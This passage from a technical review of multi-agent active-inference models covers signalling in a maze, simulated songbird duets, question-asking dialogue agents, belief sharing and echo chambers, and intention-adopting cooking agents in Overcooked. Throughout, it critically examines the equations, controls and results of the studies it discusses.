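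The detour could still score better on ambiguity, the term that Maisto and colleagues call epistemic. Ambiguity is low where the model expects a clear cue about the joint goal, and the distance formula determines where that is. The table below gives white's contribution to the ambiguity of this cue on the first trial. Grey's contribution is the same for both routes if grey moves the same way.

| Step | Short route | Ambiguity | Long route | Ambiguity |
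|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.69 | 18 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.69 | 17 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 10 (red) | 0 | 14 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 10 (red) | 0 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10 (red) | 0 | 10 (red) | 0 |
| Total | | 1.4 | | 2.5 |

The short route reaches the button, the least ambiguous place, two steps sooner, although the long route is slightly less ambiguous in the first two steps. On this calculation, the long route beats only a short plan that begins with two waits, which would total 2.8.

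The calculation agrees with what the other agents do. In Simulation 1, agents that split their belief evenly between two goals score the direct plans best. On the first trial of Simulation 2, the follower is just as uncertain and also takes the short route. Maisto and colleagues report in their preprint that only the leader's best-scoring plan takes the long route on that trial.

The leader uses the same distance scores as the follower and is no more uncertain, so uncertainty about a shared goal cannot fully explain the leader's detour. The difference may come from how its belief is split, from its stricter definition of a win, or from its role-dependent preferences, whose values the main text does not give. The ablation shows that the epistemic term matters, but the printed equations do not explain why it favours the detour only for the leader. Finding the cause would require running the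 code and changing these settings one at a time.

The later decline in signalling raises a similar problem. Maisto and colleagues attribute it to the follower's growing certainty, which lowers the epistemic value of the long route. But beliefs carried over between trials are capped at 0.7, so the entropy of the leader's belief at the start of a trial falls only from 0.69 to 0.61. Over the same range, the attention factor in the distance score drops from 1 to 0.8, which makes the places in the maze less distinct. This drop may cause some of the decline in signalling, and a run that held the factor at 1 would show how much.

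As Maisto and colleagues say, their score contains no separate reward for being understood. But they built the follower's uncertainty into the leader's belief and used a formula to specify which places are informative, and these choices partly replace the recognition term in the 2013 theory. Unlike that theory, their model does not simulate what the partner will conclude.

### A partner who cannot see

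A leader that takes the long route to signal its goal should stop doing so if it knows that its partner cannot see, whereas a leader that merely scores certain places highly would take that route anyway. Neither the main text nor the preprint's supplementary controls include a simulation with a follower that cannot see.

The structure of the model is enough to predict the result of the first trial. The leader's hidden states are the two positions and the joint goal, none of which represents what the follower can see. If the researchers blinded the follower but left the leader's model unchanged, the leader's scores before its first move would be the same, so it would be just as likely to choose the long route.

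Later trials are harder to predict. A blind follower would probably press blue more often at first, which might keep the leader uncertain for longer. The leader could then signal more to a blind partner than to a sighted one.

The control would need little new code. The researchers could give only the follower the uniform table from the Simulation 1 ablation. A second version could add a hidden state to the leader's model that represents whether the follower can see. If the leader then took the short route with a blind follower and the long route with a sighted one, the case for signalling would be much stronger. But the leader would only do this if its model also represented how seeing a movement changes the follower's belief.

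People adjust their movements to help a partner even when the partner cannot see them, which complicates the human version of this test. In one experiment that Pezzulo and colleagues review, pairs had to jump different distances and land at the same moment. Neither person could see the other, but each knew how far the other had to jump. The person with the shorter jump waited longer before starting. In another experiment, people who had to press buttons in synchrony without feedback from each other made their timing less variable than when they acted alone. Both adjustments help the partner, but neither reveals a hidden goal. A human test would therefore have to look for movement changes that distinguish one goal from another, such as raising the arm early in the bottle task, and check whether they disappear when the follower cannot see.

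## Simulated duets and dialogues

The agents in the maze reveal a goal by where they walk, while other active-inference agents sing to each other, hold conversations or pass on their beliefs directly. Friston and Frith began this line of work with *A Duet for one*, which simulates a pair of songbirds. Their *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (2015) repeats the duet and adds a bird that has to learn its partner's way of singing.

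### Two birds and one song

Friston and Frith did not intend the birds as a serious model of birdsong or language. They wanted a richly structured signal that two agents could both produce and recognise. Each bird's generative model has two levels, and each level is a Lorenz attractor, a system of three equations first designed to show how unpredictable the weather is:

$$\dot x = \sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y = x(r-z)-y,\qquad \dot z = xy-bz$$

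A dot means a rate of change, and $\sigma$, $r$ and $b$ are constants ($\sigma$ is not the softmax function here). For some values of these constants, the system is chaotic. Its state circles around two "wings" without ever repeating, and two copies that start a tiny distance apart soon follow unrelated paths.

One quantity in the fast attractor sets the song's pitch, between 2 and 5 kilohertz, and another sets its volume. The slow attractor changes about ten times more slowly and controls the fast one's value of $r$. The song dies away when $r$ is low, and the bird produces a varied series of chirps when $r$ is high.

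A listening bird infers the states of both attractors from the sound. To show that the bird was predicting the song, Friston and Frith cut off the last chirps. The bird's prediction error surged, and it briefly perceived a chirp around when the missing one was due.

A simulated bird sings by predicting the sensations of singing, just as an active-inference agent moves its arm by predicting the sensations of movement. When Friston and Frith had a bird listen closely to itself as it sang, the song broke down into faint, high-pitched noise. The bird's model did not include the delay before it heard its own sounds, so they arrived slightly later than it predicted. The bird treated the mismatch as an error, and each correction also came late.

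Lowering the precision of the bird's hearing by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, restored the song. The birds need this reduction to sing, so they cannot sing and listen at once. Friston and Frith compare the problem to the way people stumble over their words when they hear their own voice with a delay. They add that the model could have included the delay instead, so the restriction applies to these birds but not to every active-inference agent.

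In the duet, the birds swap roles every two seconds, and their precisions change with the role:

| Role | Log-precision of sensations from the vocal organ | Log-precision of hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | −8 | 2 |
| Singing | 0 | −2 |

These are natural logarithms, so hearing is about 55 ($e^4$) times as precise in a listening bird as in a singing one. A listening bird's predictions about its own voice have almost no effect on its muscles, so it stays quiet.

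Friston and Frith fixed the two-second schedule themselves and acknowledge that they did not model how a bird would know when to listen and when to sing. The textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quoted in Lundh's (2026) review of the same name, has a more appealing explanation of turn-taking. A bird that expects the song but hears silence has a prediction error, which it can remove by singing. In the 2015 duets, however, a bird starts singing when its precisions switch.

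Both birds begin with random expectations. Their songs drift apart, as chaotic systems do, when the birds cannot hear each other, but synchronise almost at once when they can. By the end of the first turn, the listener's expectations nearly match the singer's. The listener then takes up the song where the singer left off, and each turn adds new material rather than repeating what came before.

Hearing makes such a difference because the listener can use it to reduce the gap between the two birds' states faster than the gap grows. Suppose the gap doubles every second. If the birds can't hear each other, a gap of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten seconds. If the listener can hear and also removes three quarters of the gap each second, the gap halves every second instead, and a gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 in ten seconds. If the listener removed less than half each second, the gap would still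 grow.

Mathematicians call this kind of coupling generalised synchrony, which means that an observer who knows the state of one system can predict the state of the other. The duet is the simplest case, in which the two birds' states match one to one. Friston and Frith propose generalised synchrony as a mathematical picture of communication, but synchrony alone shows only that two systems influence each other. In their historical example, Christiaan Huygens saw pendulum clocks fall into step through tiny movements of the beams that held them, with no inference involved. The evidence that the birds infer something comes from their equations and from tests such as the missing chirp.

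### Learning a partner's way of singing

In the first duet, both birds had the same model from the start. To study how two different models might become the same, Friston and Frith varied a parameter, $\theta$, which controls how strongly the slow attractor drives the fast one. The first bird started with $\theta = 0.5$ and sang a plainer song than the second, which started with $\theta = 1$. After each one-second exchange, each bird revised its estimate of $\theta$ and used it as the prior for the next exchange, with a precision of 64 (a standard deviation of 0.125). The birds therefore began four standard deviations apart.

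Over 32 exchanges the two values converged, the first bird came to sing a richer song, and the birds synchronised. When Friston and Frith repeated the run with the birds out of earshot of each other, both forgot how to sing, and their songs had disappeared by about the sixteenth exchange. This happened because the birds learn mainly while listening, and the best explanation of silence is a song with no chirps.

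Friston and Frith conclude that the birds were teaching each other, because even the better singer lost its song without a partner. But this control removed both the partner and all outside sound, so the result does not show which loss mattered. A bird that heard a recording of a rich song might have kept its own just as well, which would mean that it needed something to listen to but not a partner that adapts to it.

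The learning problem was also small, since the birds differed in only one number. Friston and Frith report needing several tries to find a version the birds could learn efficiently.

### One model in place of a regress

The shared model is also an answer to an old puzzle about theory of mind. If everything Anna senses comes from Ben, she needs a model of him. But Ben is modelling Anna, so her model of him has to include his model of her, which includes her model of him, and so on without end.

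Friston and Frith argue that the regress disappears if both parties use the same model for the behaviour, whoever produces it. The expectations are then, in their words, "neither yours nor mine, they are *our* expectations". In a duet, Anna therefore doesn't need to model Ben's mind. She predicts what she herself would sing next, and Ben sings it because he has the same model and has reached the same point in the song.

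This works for the birds because the only thing left to infer about the partner is its place in the song. A listening bird's model has hidden states for the song but none for its partner's goals. If the partner switched to a warning call with a different structure, the listener would try to explain it as a passage of the usual song. Friston and Frith say that the simulations worked only because both birds had the same model. The duet therefore demonstrates that agents can infer the state of a shared song, but it offers little evidence about whether they can infer the goal of a partner unlike themselves. Models that give the partner separate beliefs have to stop the regress in some other way, such as by fixing the number of levels.

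Friston and Frith also discuss a less equal exchange, in which one person explains a new concept to another. The learner's prediction errors show that his concept is still not right, and the teacher's show that the learner has not yet understood. Their two models differ, and the teacher has to wonder what the learner is thinking. This is much closer to inferring a partner's mind than what the simulated birds do.

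Later theoretical work keeps the shared model but allows for different viewpoints. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024) borrow the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term "protention", the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen. They propose that members of a group share a goal when they share such anticipations. Their mathematical framework represents these shared anticipations as a shared generative model and lets each agent predict its companions' behaviour as well as its own.

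### A duet that stays broken

Two agents can use the same equations and still settle in different states. In *A Broken Duet*, Medrano and Sajid (2024) choose constants for the Lorenz equations ($\sigma = 0.12$, $r = 0$, $b = -0.6$) that disconnect the two wings, so a system that starts on one can never reach the other. They treat each wing as a different interpretation of what a speaker says.

The listener hears only $0.5y + z$. The wings are mirror images in $x$ and $y$, so the sound only partly reveals which wing produced it. Medrano and Sajid compare this to hearing "ship" or "sheep" in an unfamiliar accent. The speaker starts at (0.8, −3, 0) and the listener at the mirror image, (−0.8, 3, 0), so the listener begins with the wrong interpretation.

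Medrano and Sajid then set two precisions to either 1 or $e^4$ (about 55). Internal precision is the listener's confidence in how its own states evolve, and external precision is its confidence in the sounds it predicts.

| Internal precision | External precision | Does the listener track the sound? | Does it reach the speaker's wing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes |
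| Low | High | Yes | No |
| High | High | Yes | No, and its state stays erratic |

High external precision caused the harm, while firm beliefs about how the narrative unfolds caused none on their own. Medrano and Sajid compare a listener with high external precision to a native speaker who has rigid expectations about pronunciation and grammar, and one with low external precision to a more flexible non-native speaker.

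In both failures, the listener followed the sound accurately but misunderstood it. An experimenter who measured only how well the listener predicted its partner would have counted them as successes.

The misunderstanding lasts partly because the listener never answers the speaker, so neither can ask a question or notice a puzzling reply. A version with two-way exchange would show how often ordinary conversation repairs the error.

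### Twenty Questions

In *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2020) give two agents a small language for talking about two objects, one above the other. Each object is a red or green square or triangle, so there are 16 possible scenes. The upper level of an agent's model contains beliefs about the scene, the topic and the stage of the exchange (prompt, question or answer). The lower level turns these into words, such as "Is a red triangle above?" The speaker says the words that are most probable under its beliefs, and the listener updates its beliefs to fit those words.

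In one conversation, one agent is confident about the scene and the other is not. The uncertain agent asks questions and learns its partner's view of the scene after four, the fewest that could guarantee an answer if all 16 scenes were equally likely. It then answers two questions correctly.

In a run where a fixed source gave true answers, the agent first asked about shape alone rather than shape and colour together. Friston and colleagues explain this by a slight preference for hearing "yes", which is more likely for the simpler question. The simpler question is also more informative, because a question with an even chance of a "yes" removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.56 nats for one with a one-in-four chance.

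But the agents choose questions to reduce their own uncertainty, not their partner's. When Friston and colleagues reversed the roles, the confident agent asked questions without considering what its partner did not know. The partner learned much more slowly, and the two still disagreed after four answers.

In the reversed conversation, the uncertain agent answered "not sure" to the first two questions. The third question was about a combination of colour and shape, which had only a one-in-four chance of being right, so the agent said "no". It then heard its own "no" and became convinced that the upper object could not be a red triangle. These agents do not represent who is speaking, and the modellers arrange the turns by hand, so an agent cannot tell its own guess from its partner's knowledge.

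The agent also began to favour a green square. Ruling out the red triangle leaves three combinations, two of them green and two of them square. These agents keep separate beliefs about colour and shape, so the agent would lean toward green and toward square even though it had learned nothing about the scene.

### Agreement about nothing

Friston and colleagues also paired two uncertain agents. Both answered "not sure" when they could, and both stayed uncertain. When the modellers set the probability of that answer to zero, the agents had to guess yes or no, took these guesses as evidence, and became confident of the same scene. Friston and colleagues call this a *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, but add that it could also be seen as joint creative thinking.

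The simulation contained no scene, so the answer the agents agreed on did not describe anything real. If the modellers had included a scene that neither agent could see, that answer would have been right about one time in 16.

An agent can answer "not sure" without knowing that it is uncertain. Friston and colleagues give the example of someone thinking about numbers from 1 to 100 who has a 10% chance of saying "not sure", whatever they believe. If the person has one number in mind, they are nine times as likely to report it as to say "not sure". If all 100 numbers seem equally likely, each has a probability of 0.9%, so "not sure" becomes the most likely single answer. With only two alternatives, each would have a probability of 45%, and the person would state a guess. Whether an uncertain agent says "not sure" or guesses therefore depends on the number of alternatives and on how likely the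 modellers make "not sure".

Beasley (2026), in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, tries to explain when two agents fall into such a state. The proposal is that isolation and stress lead two people to give less weight to the outside world and more to each other. Beasley reduces the pair to one variable, $x$, a rescaled difference between their beliefs, which changes according to

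$$\dot x = r x - x^3 - h$$

Here $r$ (unrelated to the constant in the Lorenz equations) grows with the strength of mutual influence and shrinks with the weight of outside evidence, while $h$ measures how one-sided the influence is. The equation has two stable states if $h^2 < 4r^3/27$. For example, at $r = 1.5$, $h$ must lie between about −0.71 and 0.71. Within that range, a pair can remain in one state after the conditions that led to it have gone. Beasley thinks this is why shared delusions start abruptly and persist.

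Beasley's definition of $x$ as a difference between beliefs causes a serious problem. Under this definition, $x = 0$ means that the two people agree, but when $r$ is positive and $h$ is zero, agreement is unstable and $x$ settles at $\sqrt r$ or $-\sqrt r$. Taken literally, the equation implies that strong mutual influence pushes the two people a fixed distance apart, which is the opposite of a shared delusion.

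Beasley simulated this equation, not the dialogue agents. The pair ended in what Beasley calls a closed loop in 18% to 23% of the parameter combinations, and Beasley uses this figure to help explain why the condition is rare. The figure mostly reflects the formula for $r$. One version sets $r = K - 1.55E$, where coupling $K$ and outside evidence $E$ each run from 0 to 1, and counts the loop as closed if $x$ ends more than 0.4 from zero. Without noise, this requires $r$ to exceed 0.16, as it does in 23% of the combinations. With a coefficient of 1 instead of 1.55, the share would be 35%.

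Beasley acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and that the mathematics does not require active inference. The paper's more useful prediction, because clinicians could check it, is that after separation, people who had only shifted their attention to a partner's claims should recover quickly, while people whose own models had changed through learning should recover slowly. Two people with independent illnesses should not recover through separation alone. A direct test on the simulated agents would lower the probability of "not sure" in small steps to see whether agreement sets in gradually or all at once.

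### Passing beliefs around

The dialogue agents had nothing outside the conversation to check their beliefs against. By contrast, the three agents in *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) watch the same surroundings from different positions, like birds on the lookout for predators. Each broadcasts its beliefs, which the others treat as one more observation, so every agent benefits from what all three can see.

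This requires a common language, meaning all the agents map beliefs to signals in the same way. In further simulations, Friston and colleagues show that a newcomer can learn an existing language by hearing it while watching the same scenes, and that three agents without a language can develop one.

Broadcasting a belief carries a risk, because a belief mixes what an agent has just seen with what it already thought. Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, work out the consequences. An agent that adds its partner's whole belief to its own gets

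$$\ln Q = \ln P_{\text{own}} + \ln L_{\text{own}} + \ln P_{\text{partner}} + \ln L_{\text{partner}} + \text{constant}$$

where $P$ is a prior and $L$ is the evidence from the latest observation. If the two had the same prior, the agent has now counted it twice.

The error compounds quickly. Suppose an object is in one of two places, and two agents each give a probability of 0.6 to the same place. If they repeatedly exchange beliefs and treat them as fresh evidence, the probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, 0.96 and, after the fourth exchange, more than 0.99, although neither agent has seen anything new.

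Çatal and colleagues produced this effect in agents that search for an object on a network of locations. In the first simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13, and the researchers kept them from gathering evidence about its location. The agents grew more confident anyway, which the researchers call an echo chamber.

In the second simulation, four agents began with a strong belief in location 1. All of them eventually went there and found nothing, but they could not rule it out because their partners' messages outweighed what they saw. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt. For example, an agent might detect the object with a probability of 0.8 if it is there and wrongly report it with a probability of 0.2 if it is not. Seeing nothing should then divide the agent's odds on location 1 by four, from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1. If three partners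 each reported odds of 9 to 1, the agent's odds would then rise to about 1,640 to 1.

The remedy is to send only $L_{\text{partner}}$, the evidence from the partner's latest observation. Each agent then serves as an extra sensor for the others. With this change, both the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared from the simulations.

When Çatal and colleagues tested every combination of starting positions and object locations five times, however, agents that shared evidence found the object about as well as agents that shared whole beliefs. Both did better than agents that did not communicate. The harm from sharing beliefs appeared in runs that began with a misleading prior, and it may be small in searches that begin without one.

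Sharing only new evidence assumes that the partners' observations are independent, so two agents that look at the same misleading reflection would still count it twice. It also leaves out anything useful that a partner learned before the two began to communicate, because that knowledge is now part of its prior. These agents also receive their partner's evidence directly, in a format that the modellers chose, so they do not have to infer it from behaviour or assess whether the partner is telling the truth.

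### What communication is for

In most of these simulations, communication succeeds when the agents' beliefs match. Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020) turn this into a general theory of human communication in *A World Unto Itself*. They propose that people have evolved a prior belief that their mental states resemble other people's, and that people communicate to gather evidence for this belief.

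Their support comes mainly from developmental studies. Infants begin to point things out to others at 9 to 12 months, and they become dissatisfied if an adult ignores the gesture or does not look back and forth between them and the object. Human-raised apes also point occasionally, but only when they expect someone to fetch them something. Infants, at least, seem to point partly because they want to share attention.

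Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, reply that people communicate to get joint tasks done, and that matching mental states is at most a means to this. Two people carrying a couch have to do different things, since one walks forward while the other walks backward. Tison and Poirier anticipate the response that the two still share an overall plan. The maze agents support that response, because each of their policies lists moves for both agents. But Tison and Poirier point out that people also speak while carrying the couch, for instance to tell a partner to go forward, and that they do so to change what the partner does.

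Commands are even harder for the alignment theory to explain. A mother who tells her son to tie his shoes is not satisfied if he merely wants to tie them. Her command might be said to give him her prediction that the shoes will be tied, but Tison and Poirier answer that if he tries and fails, she will tie them herself, so she wanted the result, not a matching prediction. Active inference can explain this case without a special prior for alignment, because the mother prefers the shoes to be tied and speaking is one policy that may bring that about. By the same reasoning, an agent could steer a partner toward goals the partner does not share, which becomes a risk when the partner is a person.

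Tison and Poirier's remaining objections concern which beliefs people should align, and how far. They cite experiments in which partners who copied each other's words indiscriminately did worse at a joint task, while partners who matched only task-related words did better. Two people cooking together could also align their beliefs efficiently by discussing tomorrow's rain, but they are more likely to mention where the flour is. Vasil and colleagues could respond that people give more precision to the beliefs that matter at the time. Tison and Poirier would welcome that change but argue that only the goal of the joint action can determine which beliefs matter.

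That argument is persuasive against the claim that alignment is the whole purpose of communication, but it does not rule out alignment as one motive among several, which is all that the infant studies require. The *folie à deux* run also counts against using alignment as the measure of success, because those two agents had ample evidence that they were alike but knew nothing about any scene.

A simulation could compare the two accounts by giving two pairs of agents the same joint task, in which each partner needs different information. One pair would prefer to have matching beliefs, and the other would prefer only to complete the task. If Tison and Poirier are right, the first pair should spend some of its messages on matters unrelated to the task, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, and finish later than the second pair.

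## Adopting a partner's inferred intention in a cooking game

Unlike agents that have to press the same button or agree about a scene, which succeed once their beliefs match, two cooks often have to do different things at the same time. In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) built agents for a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. In their model, HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents), each agent guesses what its partner intends and lets the guess shift its own intention. They call this belief resonance and set its strength with a single number, the susceptibility parameter.

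To make a soup, the cooks bring three onions or three tomatoes to a pot, one at a time. When the soup is ready, one cook picks it up with a plate and takes it to the serving area. An onion soup earns the pair 20 points and a tomato soup 15. Two orders are always open, and a new random order replaces each one the cooks fill.

### Goals, intentions and what the kitchen allows

Each agent has two layers of beliefs about itself. The goal layer assigns a probability to each soup the agent might be working on, and the intention layer assigns one to each of about a dozen short jobs, such as fetching the nearest onion, using a pot, handing over an item on a shared counter, or waiting.

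Both layers combine information from above and below. For the intention layer, the information from above is the set of jobs that the current goal requires, in no particular order. A tomato soup requires tomatoes, a plate, a pot and a delivery, but no onion. The information from below is which jobs are possible in the kitchen at that moment. For example, an agent that is already holding something cannot pick up a plate, so that job gets a value of zero. The agents follow a recipe in the right order mainly because the later steps are impossible until they have done the earlier ones.

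At each time step, the agent averages the information from above with its previous belief, which gives a prediction, $P^+$. It averages the information from below with the same previous belief, which gives the evidence, $P^-$. Pöppel and colleagues describe these steps as Kalman filters, a standard way to estimate a quantity from noisy signals, but they fix the weights at 0.5, so the steps are plain averages. The agent then combines the two results:

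$$P = P^+ + K\,(P^- - P^+),\qquad K=\frac{F}{F+\pi}$$

Here $F$ is the entropy of the prediction plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the evidence, and $\pi$ (a precision, not a policy) is the logarithm of one over the variance of the difference between the prediction and the evidence. $K$ generally grows as the evidence departs from the prediction, so the agent relies more on evidence from the kitchen when its prediction is poor.

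### Guessing the partner's intention

The agent interprets a partner's action by working out the single action it would take next in the same situation, given each possible intention and goal. It assigns that action a likelihood of 0.9 under that intention and goal. The article does not specify how to divide the remaining 0.1 among the other five actions, but an even split would give each 0.02.

Suppose the partner is equally likely to be fetching a plate, which would take it left, or a tomato, which would take it up. When it steps left, the probability that it is fetching a plate rises to 0.9/0.92, or 0.98. The agent then applies a softmax with a strength of 2, which lowers this to 0.87. This keeps the agent from becoming so certain that it reacts slowly when the partner changes goals. If the partner then steps up toward the tomatoes, the probability that it is fetching a plate falls from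 0.87 to below 0.2.

The softening limits the agent's confidence in its partner's intention to at most 88% with two options and 40% with twelve. Pöppel and colleagues also add 0.1 to every probability before the softmax, to keep unlikely options under consideration. As printed, this has no effect, because adding the same number to every input leaves the output of a softmax unchanged.

### Adopting the intention

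The agent mixes its guess about the partner, $Q$, into its own prediction:

$$P' = P^+ + S\,(Q - P^+)$$

where $S$ is the susceptibility, a number from 0 to 1. It then brings in the evidence from the kitchen as before, so the final belief is a weighted average of three parts:

$$P = (1-K)(1-S)\,P^+ + (1-K)\,S\,Q + K\,P^-$$

Pöppel and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent whose partner is fetching a plate while an obstacle blocks the agent's own way to the plates. Suppose the agent's prediction is 0.5 for fetching a tomato and 0.5 for fetching a plate. The obstacle rules out the plate, which puts the tomato at 1, and averaging that with a previous belief of 0.5 gives evidence of 0.75 for the tomato. $F$ is then 0.84 and $\pi$ is 2.77, so $K$ is 0.23. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.87 to its partner wanting a plate, its own probability of fetching a tomato changes as follows:

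| Susceptibility | After adopting the partner's intention | After the kitchen evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The agent acts on its most probable intention. At a susceptibility of 0.1 it fetches a tomato, but at 0.5 it sets off for a plate it cannot reach. The researchers say the kitchen evidence validates the adopted intention, but averaging cannot rule out an impossible option as multiplying by zero would.

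In both the published article and the accepted manuscript, the last step appears with its sign reversed, as $P = P' + K(P' - P^-)$. Used as printed, this formula would push the agent away from what the kitchen allows. At a susceptibility of 0.1, the probability of fetching a tomato would fall to 0.40, and the agent would head for the blocked plates. According to the text, the model reduces to the simpler rule when susceptibility is zero, which is true only with the sign corrected. The formula is therefore almost certainly a misprint. Anyone rebuilding the model can check it against the researchers' released code.

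Once the agent has an intention, it uses A*, a standard path-search algorithm, to find a path to the object it needs. The search does not account for the partner's likely next moves, so the two agents can block each other. They can also keep switching between conflicting plans. To discourage this switching, the modellers lower the probability of any intention that an agent has just abandoned.

Pöppel and colleagues regard this way of selecting an intention as "a form of active inference", but they use the term much more loosely than the modellers of the button maze do. A HAICA agent never scores a policy by its expected free energy, so it has no epistemic reason to find out what its partner wants or to make its own goal easier to read. It also doesn't search for beliefs that minimise $F$; $F$ only helps to set a weight. The experiments therefore mainly test one mechanism, adopting a partner's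 intention, which a designer could add to many other kinds of agent.

### Five kitchens

The researchers used five kitchens:

- In the asymmetric kitchen, a row of counters with two pots separates the agents, and each could make soup alone.
- The spacey kitchen also lets each agent work alone, but the two share the floor.
- In the cramped kitchen, the agents easily get in each other's way.
- The ring kitchen makes blocking even more of a problem.
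- In the forced kitchen, one agent can reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots, so neither can make a soup alone.

They tested every pair of susceptibilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 20 episodes of 400 time steps for each setting.

When both agents knew the orders, adopting the partner's intention barely helped. In the asymmetric kitchen, the average score rose from 268.5 with no adoption to 270.5 with the best pair of susceptibilities, 0 and 0.2. The standard errors are 3.6 and 3.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. No kitchen showed a significant gain, and the best pairs always included one agent with a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1.

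Pöppel and colleagues expected adoption to matter most in the ring and forced kitchens, where the agents depend on each other. But the agents managed there without it, largely because of the hand-over job. If an agent is holding an onion and cannot reach a pot, the most useful thing it can do is put the onion on a shared counter, whatever its partner intends. The modellers did not program when to hand things over, but they put the job on the list and made it less likely when the agent could use the item itself.

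The agents also had little to infer, because two identical cooks who can both read the orders have few characteristics hidden from each other. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) argues that a test of partner modelling needs "collaborative pressure", meaning that an agent's best policy depends on hidden characteristics of its partner.

In a second experiment, only one agent knew the orders. The other always gave both soups equal probability, so it could learn what to cook only from the kitchen and its partner, like the follower in the maze. Scores fell without adoption, but with the best susceptibilities they recovered in every kitchen except the forced one, often to nearly the level of two informed agents. The best susceptibility was 0 or 0.1 for the informed agent, while for the uninformed agent it ranged from 0.2 in the spacey kitchen to 0.9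 in the ring.

This is the best evidence in the study that inferring a partner's goal helps. Setting susceptibility to zero removes the partner's influence on the agent's beliefs but doesn't change what the agent can see in the kitchen, such as two onions already in a pot. This ablation is cleaner than the one in the maze, which also removed the agents' evidence about which button they had just pressed.

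However, if the game draws each order independently and with equal odds, the two open orders are for different soups half the time. In those cases, equal probabilities are correct and either soup will fill an order, so the uninformed agent has less to discover. The researchers also report only team scores, not how often the agent guessed its partner's goal correctly, so it is unclear whether scores recovered because the guesses were right.

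Pöppel and colleagues suspect that the agent beside the pots in the forced kitchen has little choice about what to do, whether or not it knows the orders. The agent beside the ingredients therefore learns little from watching it and has to guess. An informed agent might solve this problem by signalling, for instance by refusing the wrong vegetable, but HAICA gives it no reason to signal.

### When both agents follow

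Scores fell sharply when both agents' susceptibility exceeded 0.6, and in the worst cases the pair completed no orders. Neither agent led, because each kept replacing its own intention with its guess about the other's.

Copying can also be the wrong response even when the guess is correct. If one cook is fetching the only plate the pair needs, the other should do something else. Adopting the partner's goal, such as making tomato soup, is useful more often than adopting its current job. But each agent in the model has a single susceptibility value for both layers, so an agent that readily follows its partner's choice of soup is also drawn toward the same plate. A version with a separate value for each layer would show whether the benefit comes from sharing goals and the harm from copying jobs. Copying a job can sometimes help too, because a soup needs three vegetables and both cooks can fetch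 them.

The order in which an agent combines its information also matters. When the agents considered the kitchen first and the partner last, only low susceptibilities worked. In the ring, forced and cramped kitchens, pairs mostly failed to complete any orders if either agent's susceptibility exceeded 0.5. This is because, in the reversed order, a susceptibility of 1 reduces the weight of the kitchen evidence to zero, so the agent pursues its partner's intention even if it cannot carry it out. In the original order, the kitchen evidence keeps its weight of $K$ even when susceptibility is 1.

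### Trained agents in the same kitchens

Pöppel and colleagues compared HAICA with agents from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Those agents were neural networks that had learned by playing with a population of similar agents. They made only onion soup, so HAICA did the same for the comparison. A HAICA agent could still adopt its partner's current job, but it did not need to infer which soup its partner was making.

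HAICA scored slightly below the trained agents in the cramped, ring and forced kitchens, but clearly higher in the asymmetric kitchen, where the trained agents tended to use only one of the two pots. A planner that computed nearly optimal joint plans beat HAICA in the two kitchens where Carroll and colleagues could run it.

In all these comparisons, the agents worked with copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues' main finding is that scores with copies poorly predict how well an agent works with people. Their trained agents did much worse with a model of human play than with their copies. In a study with 60 people, an agent trained with a human model scored higher than agents trained only with other agents. In the ring kitchen, these agents usually expected a partner to circulate in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

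HAICA might avoid some of these collisions because it revises its beliefs at every step and does not need its partner to carry out half of a joint plan. But the researchers paired it only with other HAICA agents, which differed at most in their susceptibilities and in whether they knew the orders.

The kitchen also affects how much a high score shows about an agent's ability to adapt to its partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately and then swapped their partners, a test known as cross-play. In the asymmetric kitchen, the average score was 278 whether the partner was familiar or unfamiliar. In the ring kitchen, it fell from 214 with familiar partners to 96 with unfamiliar ones. The asymmetric kitchen, where HAICA did best, is therefore one in which trained agents did not need to adapt to each other.

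Even in the ring, the cross-play score seems to have fallen mostly because training episodes started from too narrow a range of situations, not because the agents failed to understand their partners. When Gessler and colleagues widened that range, still without mixing partners, the score rose to 198. They conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and their new version gives each cook different information. Pöppel and colleagues had already tried something similar in their experiment with one uninformed agent.

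Trained agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many partners in many generated kitchens. In games with 73 people in two kitchens new to it, the agent scored higher than every method they compared it with. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's action, and removing this component clearly lowered its cross-play scores. In a second task, which closely resembles the button maze, they tested agents with unfamiliar partners and new goal locations. An agent that had also trained with many goal locations, but only with itself as a partner, did about half as well as theirs.

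HAICA also needs a clear view of its partner's actions. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it tends to do. With 12 unfamiliar partners in an open layout, their method scored 249.0 and the next best method scored 165.5.

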